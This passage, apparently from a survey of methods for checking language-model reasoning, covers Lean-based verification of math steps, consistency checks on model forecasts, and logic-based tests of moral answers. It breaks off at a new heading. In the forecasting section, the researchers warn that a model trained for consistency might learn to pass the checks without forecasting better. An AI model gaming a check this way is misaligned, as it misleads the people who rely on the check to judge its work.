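Liu and colleagues analyzed 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems. GPT-4o turned 30,809 of them (71%) into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, rated 81% of the statements as good matches for the original steps. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. One mistake can make the answer wrong even when many other steps are sound, so whether a single step was proved is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right.

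Safe therefore feeds the whole sequence of states, without the mathematics, to a small neural network that estimates the chance that the answer is right. It combines this estimate with the score of a process reward model, a language model trained to rate steps by how likely they are to lead to a right answer.

The researchers tested Safe on three sets of problems: GSM8K (grade school), MATH-500 (high school) and CollegeMath. For each problem, Safe chose one of five solutions. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. Its last column shows the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the five solutions could reach.

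| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best ordinary reward model | States alone | Safe | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 58.1% | 55.1% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 34.7% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 40.8% | 49.7% | 48.2% | 52.4% | 62.6% |

The states alone raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points over a single solution, a large gain for a network that isn't given the mathematics. But its input does include the number of steps in each solution, so some of the gain may come from length rather than from Lean's results.

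Safe's advantage over the best ordinary reward model was small, ranging from −0.5 to 3.0 points across the four models and three sets of problems. Part of this advantage probably comes from combining two scores, since the best pair of ordinary reward models came within 0.4 to 2.3 points of Safe on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the advantage was at most one point. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models made too few mistakes there for the network to learn from. Safe also needs roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model.

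### LeanSide: checking proofs written by students

A student who submits a proof wants to know which step is wrong, so a score for the whole solution isn't enough. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker built for an undergraduate linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students type their proofs or upload a photo of handwritten ones, and they don't need to know Lean.

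LeanSide splits a student's proof into its smallest claims and writes each as a separate Lean statement, with a placeholder where the proof should be. Another component tries to prove the statements only after they have been written. This order makes it harder for the system to replace the student's argument with a better one. If every claim passes, LeanSide tests whether the claims together prove the theorem. A language model then translates the Lean statements and error messages back into ordinary language, so students can compare each interpretation with what they meant.

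Mathlib isn't enough for LeanSide, which uses fast models to give quick feedback. These models are weak at finding proofs, so the researchers added a library of small theorems for each exercise. Some correspond to points in the grading rubric. If a single step in a student's proof uses more than one of these, LeanSide warns that the step is a large jump, even though Lean can prove it.

In the user study, 23 students worked with LeanSide for up to 90 minutes each and submitted 137 proofs. Course experts judged 56 of the proofs fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step, and 24 correct so far but incomplete. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as wrong and 4 as incomplete, together more than a quarter of them.

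The results look better step by step:

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 | 22 |
| Translated faithfully | 1,020 | 95 |
| Judged wrongly, among faithful translations | 40 | 1 |

A false alarm occurs when the checker marks a correct step or proof as wrong. LeanSide raised false alarms on 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully, and proofs averaged about eight steps. If false alarms were independent, more than a quarter of correct proofs would contain at least one. The actual figure was 11 in 56, or about 20%.

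Some false alarms came from unusual strategies, for which the added library had no suitable theorems. Others came from missing types. If a student writes a matrix as a product UΣV without giving the dimensions of U, Σ and V, LeanSide may treat the factors as ordinary numbers.

Lean never checked the one wrong step that passed, because LeanSide had classified it as a repetition of a known fact and doesn't verify such steps. That count excludes the 22 wrong steps that LeanSide translated unfaithfully. In many of these cases, the translator had corrected a small error, such as a missing transpose, and Lean could then prove the corrected claim. The true number of false approvals is therefore higher than one.

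A step can also pass for a reason the student didn't intend. One student found in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled zero. For another student, the prover had used the theorem's conclusion to justify an intermediate step.

### FaithSieve: finding the first wrong step

A prover that is good at filling gaps can hide mistakes. Suppose a proof starts from x = 2, claims that x² = 5, and concludes that x² < 10. Lean can prove the conclusion directly from x = 2 without using the false claim. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by checking each transition separately and using a Lean result only if the formal statement passes a check of its meaning.

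FaithSieve represents a proof as a tree of states. Each state lists the current assumptions and goal, and each branch is one inference. In one example, the proof treats odd and even values of m separately, which creates two states. One has the assumption that m is odd and the goal n = m = 1, and the other has the assumption that m is even and the goal n = 3 and m = 2.

The system then works out what each inference has to establish. A split into cases must cover every possibility, and a proposed example must have the required properties. If a step both states a new fact and replaces the goal with a simpler one, FaithSieve checks the fact first so that the step can't use it as a premise before it has been established.

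Formally checking every inference would take too many resources, so a language model first rates how suspicious each one looks. FaithSieve then examines the earliest suspicious inference and up to six before it. On the olympiad problems, this method selected 32% of the inferences as candidates for formal checking. The selected inferences included the first error in 23 of a sample of 25 wrong proofs.

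Claims that contain only numbers go to an arithmetic program. For the rest, a model writes a Lean statement, and another check compares it with the original claim:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall

Each score lies between 0 and 1. The premise and conclusion scores measure how well the statement preserves the original assumptions and claim, respectively. The overall score covers errors such as reversing an implication. Suppose the translator drops "x is positive" from the step that goes from x² > 9 to x > 3. The statement then keeps only one of the two premises, so the premise score is 0.5. If the conclusion score is 1 and the overall score is 0.8, the combined score is √0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.57. If a score is too low, the model revises the statement, and if no version passes, the check is inconclusive.

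When a statement passes, Lean tries for up to ten minutes to prove either the claim or its negation, depending on how suspicious the inference looked. One proof derived a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. FaithSieve kept the equations as hypotheses and proved that a is not 4/3. Wang and colleagues give the correct value as 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean proof, which only rules out 4/3.

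The researchers tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o had written for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error, if any, in each proof. The table compares GPT-5.4 as a model judge that read each proof once with FaithSieve using the same model.

| | Olympiad: judge | Olympiad: FaithSieve | University: judge | University: FaithSieve |
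|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the first error, or correctly reported none | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Right about whether the proof was correct | 88.3% | 93.7% | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Correct proofs marked wrong | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Wrong proofs marked correct | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve more than halved the false alarms but did not reduce the false approvals. A likely reason is that a Lean proof can show that a step the judge wrongly flagged is correct, but an error the judge doesn't flag may never be checked in Lean.

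Further tests on the olympiad problems show that the results also depend on the parts around Lean. With the small inferences but no formal checks, GPT-5.4 scored 73.4%, so most of its gain came with the formal evidence. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 53.7% to 71.1% without formal checks and to 74.0% with them, so it gained mainly from splitting the reasoning into small inferences. Without the small inferences, GPT-5.4 fell to 60.9%. When the check of meaning was weakened or disabled, it scored 70.9%, slightly below the plain judge, so formal evidence about the wrong statement was worse than no formal evidence.

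Checking whether a Lean statement keeps the original meaning is itself unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the FaithSieve filter had accepted. Some were trivially true, and others added assumptions or weakened the claim. Of the statements FaithSieve accepted, 89% were faithful, but so were 85% of all 135.

In one test, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 used about 125,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, 137 times as many as the judge. However, giving judges more tokens didn't make them as accurate as FaithSieve. On the university problems, taking the most common of five verdicts scored 76.0%, as did using two critics with an adjudicator. In a separate test on 200 simpler reasoning problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.0% with FaithSieve and 51.0% with 241 votes, which used about the same number of tokens.

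### What to do with an undecided step

The three systems treat a step that Lean can neither prove nor refute in different ways:

| System | Treatment of an undecided step | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Records its state and weighs it with all the others | A sound solution may lose to a worse one, but no single step rules it out |
| LeanSide | Marks it as unverified and shows an error message | Few false approvals, more false alarms |
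| FaithSieve | Treats the result as inconclusive and leaves the decision to a language model and its other evidence | Errors in both directions, depending on the model |

LeanSide's prover looks only for proofs, so if LeanSide had accepted every unproved step, it would have avoided the 40 false alarms but also accepted nearly all the wrong steps.

False alarms matter less when users can recognize them. The students, like the experts, recognized 99% of the inaccurate feedback as inaccurate, often because a single step was easy to judge. They then tried again, added detail, or stopped because they were confident in the step. But some students without a clear strategy listed facts from the textbook, and when LeanSide couldn't verify one that was true but irrelevant, they thought it was false.

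An undecided answer can also make a proof of a different answer less trustworthy. Bourigault and colleagues sampled many solutions to each MATH-500 problem, grouped them by final answer, and tried to prove the answers in Lean. The most common proved answer was right 96% of the time when the proved answers accounted for most of the samples, but only 20% when they accounted for few. The statements Lean proved were true, but only about 43% of the proofs the researchers audited were faithful to the problem. Others proved something irrelevant, or just that a number equals itself.

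Their system therefore gives no verdict when too many answers remain undecided. With a stronger translator, it accepted an answer for about 48% of problems, and 98% of those answers were right. Choosing the most common answer, without Lean, gave an answer for every problem and was right 91% of the time.

Checks that run during the reasoning can report an inconclusive result to the model. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove both a step and its negation. If neither attempt succeeds, the model may proceed with caution and do its own check of the step, so a false step can still get through. *Magenta* (2026) also avoids rejecting the mathematics when a check is inconclusive, classifying timeouts, missing library theorems and ambiguous failures as faults in the Lean code.

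In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use Lean more strictly, to train a model. They sample several solutions and try to verify the most common answer in Lean. If Lean verifies it, the solutions that reached it earn a reward. If not, those solutions usually receive a small penalty, and the solutions with less common answers are scored against one another. This keeps the model from learning a common wrong answer. But a correct answer that Lean cannot verify receives the same penalty, and the model cannot overrule the false alarm as LeanSide's students can.

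## How separate answers are checked against each other

No program can prove today that a kettle will break next year, but a program can check whether that forecast conflicts with another. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana that her new kettle has a 10% chance of breaking in its first year and a 5% chance of breaking in its first two years. Dana can tell now that at least one of these figures is wrong, because a kettle that breaks in its first year also breaks within its first two. A checker can detect such a conflict from the relation between the two questions, without knowing the right answer to either.

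### Four rules and a sure loss

For forecasts, the axioms are the laws of probability. In the table, F(P) is the probability that a forecaster gives to the statement P.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 | If the kettle has a 10% chance of breaking this year, it has a 90% chance of not breaking |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P entails Q | The kettle is at least as likely to break within two years as within one |
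| Conjunction | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P ∧ Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | If two events have chances of 70% and 60%, the chance of both is between 30% and 60% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P ∧ Q) | If the kettle has a 10% chance of breaking, and the shop replaces 80% of broken kettles, the chance of a break and a replacement is 8% |

Forecasts are consistent if a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible cases would produce every one of them.

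The classic argument for obeying these rules is about betting. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and will bet at those prices. It pays $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.10, gets $1 back, and loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the two forecasts added up to less than 1, a trader could buy both tickets from the forecaster for less than $1 and be certain of a profit. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

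### Generating and scoring related questions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such relations to test language models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 broke even the negation rule on one-sentence forecasting questions. But each check had its own scale, so the results were hard to compare or combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger benchmark that measures violations of ten rules, including the four above, on a common scale.

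The researchers started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that models had written from news articles. All concerned events in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended, so the researchers could also compare the forecasts with what had happened. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, such as the negation of P, "P and Q", or "Q given P". A model scored how relevant the original questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecasters received each question separately.

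A model's answers vary slightly from run to run, so they almost never satisfy the rules exactly. The benchmark therefore measures the size of each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee. At fixed prices, the trader could repeat the same bets without limit, so the score assumes a market in which prices move as the trader buys. For a statement and its negation, the formula is:

score = −2 ln(√(F(P) × (1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(¬P)))

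Forecasts of 0.6 for a statement and 0.5 for its negation give a score of −2 ln(0.5477 + 0.4472), or about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose this as their threshold, counting any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057 because the same gap raises the score more near 0 or 1. The first forecast implies an 11% chance for the negation, while the second gives it 1%.

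The researchers also used a second score, based on a statistical test. A mismatch counts as a failure if it is larger than sampling noise would explain for a hypothetical forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulated futures.

### How far consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers tested 15 forecasters, built from eight 2024 models, and left out those that scored worse than 0.25.

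The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check, and how strongly forecasters' violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. All figures use the trader's-profit score.

| Rule | o1-mini's failures: forecasting sites | o1-mini's failures: news | Correlation: forecasting sites | Correlation: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
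| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Across all ten rules, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but this may be largely because better models do better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. The conditional rule's correlation stands out because it is high on both sets of questions, and the correlation for a version of the rule with three events is also high. These results are less likely to be luck than a single high correlation, which could easily occur by chance with so few forecasters and ten rules.

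These correlations are across whole forecasters, so they don't show that a particular forecast is more likely to be right because it agrees with the forecaster's other answers. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. A user can compare forecasters on these checks today, but has to assume that the correlation still holds for newer models and more distant events.

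They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asks a model for the probability of a statement and of its negation. It treats the two forecasts as prices and replaces them with the consistent pair that a trader exploiting the inconsistency would move them to. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, become about 0.55 and 0.45. The program can repeat this on its own output several times.

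After four rounds with GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, failures of the negation rule fell from 43% to 9%, but failures of the conjunction rule rose from 20% to 65% and failures of the conditional rule from 88% to 96%. The Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, while doing the same with paraphrases improved it slightly, to 0.175. The researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy and warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to pass the checks without forecasting better.

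### A forecaster that always answers 50%

The simplest way to pass most of the checks is to give every question the same answer. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation rule, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the consequence rule, because 0.5 is not greater than 0.5. It also passes the conjunction rule, which here allows any value from 0 to 0.5 for "P and Q". Of the four rules in the first table, it fails only the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

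A trader can turn that failure into a certain profit with three trades at the forecaster's prices:

- The trader sells the forecaster a ticket on "P and Q" for $0.50.
- The trader buys half a ticket on P for $0.25.
- The trader buys a ticket on "Q given P" for $0.50. This pays $1 if both events happen and nothing if only P happens. If P doesn't happen, the trader gets the $0.50 back.

The trades cost the trader $0.25 overall, and the bets then settle as follows:

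| Outcome | Half ticket on P | Ticket on "Q given P" | Owed on "P and Q" | Profit after the $0.25 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| P without Q | $0.50 | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Not P | $0 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 |

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional rule, the three-event version of that rule, and a rule that splits "P or Q" into P and "Q without P", because 0.5 does not equal 0.5 + 0.5. This may help explain why consistency on the conditional rule predicts accuracy better than consistency on the negation rule, because a model that stays close to 50% will do well on negation without knowing anything about the events.

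Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. But a forecaster could pass all ten checks by treating every original question as a separate coin toss. It would give 50% to P, 25% to "P and Q", 75% to "P or Q", and 50% to "Q given P". It would need to understand words such as "and", "not" and "given", but it wouldn't need to know anything about the events in the questions.

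### Questions that only look like opposites

The rules apply only if the questions are related in the way the check requires, which depends on what the questions mean. One of the benchmark's sample questions is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. But under its detailed terms, the landing counts if it happens by December 31, 2030, and at least one astronaut goes outside on the surface.

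Suppose a second question asks whether SpaceX will fail to land anyone on Mars before 2030, and is resolved exactly as worded. Both answers are no if a crew lands in 2029 but never leaves the spacecraft, and both are yes if a crew lands in mid-2030 and walks around. A careful forecaster could therefore give the two questions probabilities that don't add up to 1, and a checker that treated the questions as opposites would wrongly report an error.

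The model that verified the related questions had instructions to look for gaps like this. One example in its prompt pairs two questions: whether at least half of the world's people will live in Asia by 2050, and whether Asia will then have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first does not guarantee a yes to the second. Half of today's 8 billion people is 4 billion, but if the world's population fell below 6 billion, half of it would be less than 3 billion. The verifier therefore has to reject the pair.

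Badly matched questions may explain some of o1-mini's failures, but probably not most of them, because faulty paraphrases would have affected GPT-4o-mini too. On news questions, o1-mini gave inconsistent forecasts for 53% of paraphrases, compared with 27% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Checking probabilities when the labels are fixed

A later test makes such mismatches less likely. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, and gave each item three possible labels. For a pair of sentences, the first may entail the second, contradict it, or do neither. Every question included a paragraph that defined the labels and stated that exactly one applied. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was right, whether it was not right, and whether one of the other two was right. They also asked which label applied, for a total of ten questions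 per item.

They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Businesses might use such a model to decide automatically whether to flag a claim or pass a case to a person. For comparison, they ran Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, with its reasoning mode off. They obtained its probabilities in two ways, by reading off the probability that its first word would be "yes" or "no" and by having it write down a probability.

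| | Average distance of the two forecasts' sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Pairs with both forecasts on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Judged by first-word probabilities, Qwen's answers rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Software that acted on any probability above 50% would conclude that a label was right or wrong depending on which question it asked.

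Qwen's average error fell by more than half when it wrote its probabilities down, so its large violations come partly from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Double negatives could also have contributed, since "not a contradiction" is easy to misread. But when Li and colleagues left those labels out, Jev was still more consistent than Qwen's first-word probabilities.

Jev's consistency violations are too large to be random variation. The researchers asked it every question twice, and the violations were about five times what the differences between repeated answers would produce. Jev tends to give single labels too much probability. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's added up to 1.14 on average. If each probability were the price in dollars of a bet that returns $1 when its label is correct, someone who bought all three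 bets would pay $1.14 to get $1 back.

Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

### A score that allows for chance

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to models trained only to predict the next word. Such a model should treat "alcohol" as a plausible ending for both "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and "It is not true that when driving it is safe to drink". The researchers write this as a logical constraint that the word is plausible in one sentence if and only if it is plausible in the other.

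Raw word probabilities are hard to use for this because many words compete for the same place. After "A computer is not an", one small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55%, although the word fits. After "A computer is an", it gave 0.003%. Richardson and colleagues therefore adjust each probability for the number of plausible alternatives, and then calculate the chance that the constraint holds. Since some constraints are easy to satisfy by luck, they subtract the chance level:

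score = (chance that the constraint holds − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The chance level is the result when every probability in the constraint is 0.5, so a model that always answers 50% scores 0, no matter how many of the probability rules it satisfies.

This would be the wrong way to judge forecasts, because it penalizes justified uncertainty. Suppose the constraint is that exactly one of P and ¬P holds. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 obey the negation rule, but the formula treats the two predictions as independent, so they satisfy the constraint with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The chance level is 0.5, so the score is 0.04. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 break the rule but score 0.48. The score makes more sense for settled facts, such as whether a computer is an airplane, where a good model should be confident.

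Richardson and colleagues found that current models, before any further training, did poorly on their tests of negation, mutually exclusive statements and paraphrase. For some constraints, larger models did worse than smaller ones.

### Moral answers in modal logic

Unlike probabilities, which are already numbers, moral advice usually comes as prose, so someone has to translate it before a machine can compare two answers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) did this in *Incoherent by Design?* to test whether models contradict themselves when a question about the same situation is reworded.

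The researchers used four situations. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a choice between two hospital programs, and an employee who has broken company rules but is sorry. For each situation, the researchers wrote nine questions, three in the style of each of three ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their results, and virtue ethics by the character they express. They put the resulting 36 questions to three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

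The answers then had to be translated into formulas in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for what must be true and what may be true. □A means that A is true in every possible situation under consideration, and ◇A means that it is true in at least one. A branch called deontic logic adds symbols for acts that are obligatory (○), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). With these, a checker can distinguish "you may lie to her" from "you must lie to her". If you can't do both, only the first is consistent with "you may tell her the truth".

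Human annotators and agents running on Google's Gemini models did the translation together. The main text doesn't state how many annotators there were, what they changed or how often they agreed. For each combination of situation, theory and model, the researchers then compared the three answers in pairs. The table shows how many pairs they judged to conflict, calculated from the fractions they report.

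| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| All | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 19 of 108 |

Nokhiz and colleagues emphasize contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is for the dementia case under deontology, where they found conflicts in seven of nine pairs. Over the whole study, the rate was about 18%. (The averages they print for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and 13.75%, are higher than their own results imply, which is 19% and 8%.)

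### Whether the model or the translation is inconsistent

Three of the seven conflicts in the dementia case come from Llama's answers, which all end by stating what the moral correctness of the decision depends on. In simplified form, the translations are:

```
Answer 1: Correct ↔ MotivesAndConsequences
Answer 2: Correct ↔ ○(WeighHonesty ∧ ConsiderLongTerm)
Answer 3: Correct ↔ (Motives ∧ MothersNeeds)
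```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". All three formulas are true when the decision is correct and every condition to the right of ↔ holds, so they are consistent. Nokhiz and colleagues counted each pair as a conflict because together the formulas make different conditions equivalent. But the conditions become equivalent because "depends on" was translated as "if and only if". A picnic can depend on both the weather and who can come, so neither is the only condition for having it.

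For the employee's case, the translators wrote "depends on" as a simple relation between the decision and its circumstances, and those formulas produced no conflict. If they had done the same for the dementia case, its rate would have been four in nine, or 44%.

The translations also use the same symbol for whether different acts are right. The first question about the mother is whether it is right to lie to her, and the second is whether it is right to tell her the truth. The two answers can contradict each other only if a further premise connects the acts.

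In the library case, the translation made a claim stronger. Llama wrote that sending money to small rural branches was "morally justifiable" and, later, a "morally correct decision", but the formula makes it obligatory. In another answer, Llama wrote that favoring busy branches could also be morally justifiable, and the researchers counted this as a contradiction. There would have been no contradiction if the first formula had used "permitted", since a manager can have two permissible options.

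The two answers about the employee conflict only if we accept a premise that the researchers added and the model never stated. In one answer, dismissal might be the only right choice for a company that allows no exceptions. In the other, the company must look at alternatives first. The added premise is that enforcing the rule means not looking at alternatives, but a company could consider retraining the employee, decide against it, and then dismiss them. This premise makes two compatible answers fail the check, while the premises VeriCoT adds can make a bad argument pass.

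Other conflicts do seem to come from the model itself. GPT-OSS-20B wrote in one answer that a strict Kantian would condemn any lie, and in another that Kantian ethics can permit this one because the mother can no longer make her own decisions. The two claims cannot both be right about the same patient. Both answers still defend the lie, so the model's advice did not change.

Llama's advice on the hospital did change. The director can fund either pain relief for ten dying children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. When the question favored the children's program, Llama called funding it morally questionable because doing so disregards "the inherent value of human life". But Llama preferred that program when the question favored the clinic, because the program respects the dignity and worth of the children and their families.

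A reader can see this reversal at once, but a solver would not detect it because, as with "water" and "H2O", no premise connects the symbols in the two answers. Nokhiz and colleagues found the conflict by assuming that two different symbols both meant favoring the children's program, and that one cannot both disregard the value of life and respect the children's dignity. These assumptions are reasonable here, but they mean that what counted as a contradiction depended on human judgment as well as logic.

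The study also has only one answer from each model to each question. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the conflicts might have appeared even if the wording had not changed. Asking every question twice, as Li and colleagues did with Jev, would show how many. The researchers could also ask the model for only a "yes" or "no" on whether the director may fund the children's program. They could then identify opposite replies as a contradiction without translating them, but they would not be checking the model's reasons.

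## When translation into logic corrects the error it should preserve

In the dementia case, the translation produced conflicts that the model's answers may not have contained. A translation can also remove a real error. The checker then receives a correct formula in place of a wrong step, proves it, and reports that the step is sound. The benchmark FaithformBench, released in August 2026, measures how often this happens when models translate mathematical steps into Lean.

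### Three ways to change a step

The researchers distinguish three failures, which the earlier inequality can illustrate. The inequality 3 − 2x < 7 implies x > −2, but someone who forgets to reverse the inequality sign writes x < −2.

| Failure | Original step | Step that Lean receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error induction | x > −2 (sound) | x < −2 | A sound step fails |
| Silent correction | x < −2 (wrong) | x > −2 | A wrong step passes |
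| Semantic drift | x > −2 (sound) | x > −3 | The step passes, but Lean has proved a weaker claim |

Semantic drift is a change of meaning in general, so it includes changes that leave a sound step sound or a wrong step wrong.

Error induction often happens because the translator leaves out a condition. In one of the benchmark's problems, a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, and a step correctly states that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. The translator Herald kept the fact that abc = 1 but left out the condition that a, b and c are the roots. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 also have a product of 1, but their cubes add up to −1, so Lean refuted the translated statement.

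For a checker, silent correction is the worst of the three. Error induction causes a false alarm, which at least gives someone a reason to recheck the step. After a silent correction, the step has a valid proof, so nobody has a reason to recheck it. Silent correction also affects only wrong steps, so a test that uses only correct mathematics can't detect it. Safe, LeanSide and FaithSieve all depend on translators that could make this mistake.

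The researchers' main example starts from a real number x for which 3ˣ = 5. Since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ, it equals 45, but the altered step gives 51. The translator Kimina produced this statement:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

Both equations match the text, but the formalization declares x as a natural number (ℕ). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The hypothesis is therefore always false, and Lean accepts a vacuous proof.

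### Making 12,784 sound steps wrong

Measuring faithfulness usually requires experts to write or judge translations. FaithformBench avoids this by using pairs of steps, one sound and one wrong, and testing whether the translations keep that difference. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took model-written solutions to problems from four collections: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human experts had already looked for errors in these solutions, and the researchers kept the 1,179 that had none.
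2. GPT-5.2 split the solutions into steps and listed the earlier steps that each one relied on. The researchers left out 2,298 steps that only introduced something, such as "let x = 5". This left 12,784.
3. GPT-5.2 altered each step to make it wrong while changing as little as possible. Its instructions asked for plausible errors, such as a wrong sign or a missing coefficient.
4. Each translator turned both versions into Lean statements, and Lean checked that the statements were well formed.
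5. A small prover, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, made up to two attempts to prove each statement or its negation.

A faithful translation should be provable exactly when the original step is sound. So if Lean refutes the translation of a sound step, or proves the translation of a wrong one, the translator must have changed the meaning. The researchers also count a failure when a translator produces no valid Lean statement. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a translation, they don't count a failure but keep the translation in the total.

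Together, these failures give a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful. If every translation counts equally, the bound is:

lower bound = (refuted sound steps + proved wrong steps + failed translations) / all translations

Suppose two translators each receive ten pairs of steps, which makes 20 translations:

| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps: proved | 7 | 10 |
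| Sound steps: refuted | 1 | 0 |
| Sound steps: no valid Lean statement | 1 | 0 |
| Sound steps: unsettled | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong steps: refuted | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong steps: proved | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong steps: no valid Lean statement | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong steps: unsettled | 1 | 0 |
| Lower bound | (1 + 3 + 2) / 20 = 30% | (0 + 5 + 0) / 20 = 25% |

A's true rate could be higher than 30%, because the two unsettled translations might also be unfaithful. B has the better score, but a checker using B would approve five of the ten wrong steps, compared with three for A. Anyone choosing a translator for a checker should therefore look at silent corrections separately from the score.

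### Whether the altered steps were really wrong

If an alteration leaves a step true, a faithful translation will be provable, and the benchmark will wrongly count it as a silent correction. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus check whether each altered step was false. On average, the three models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be false.

This check isn't fully independent, because GPT-5.2 judged its own alterations. But four people also reviewed a sample of 219 alterations and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an alteration that the human reviewer accepted. When the researchers left out every alteration the judges had rejected, no result changed by more than 0.01.

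They also checked how GPT-5.2 had split up the solutions. In a sample of 210 steps, they found some missing or unnecessary links to earlier steps, but none that made a sound step invalid.

### Which translators correct errors

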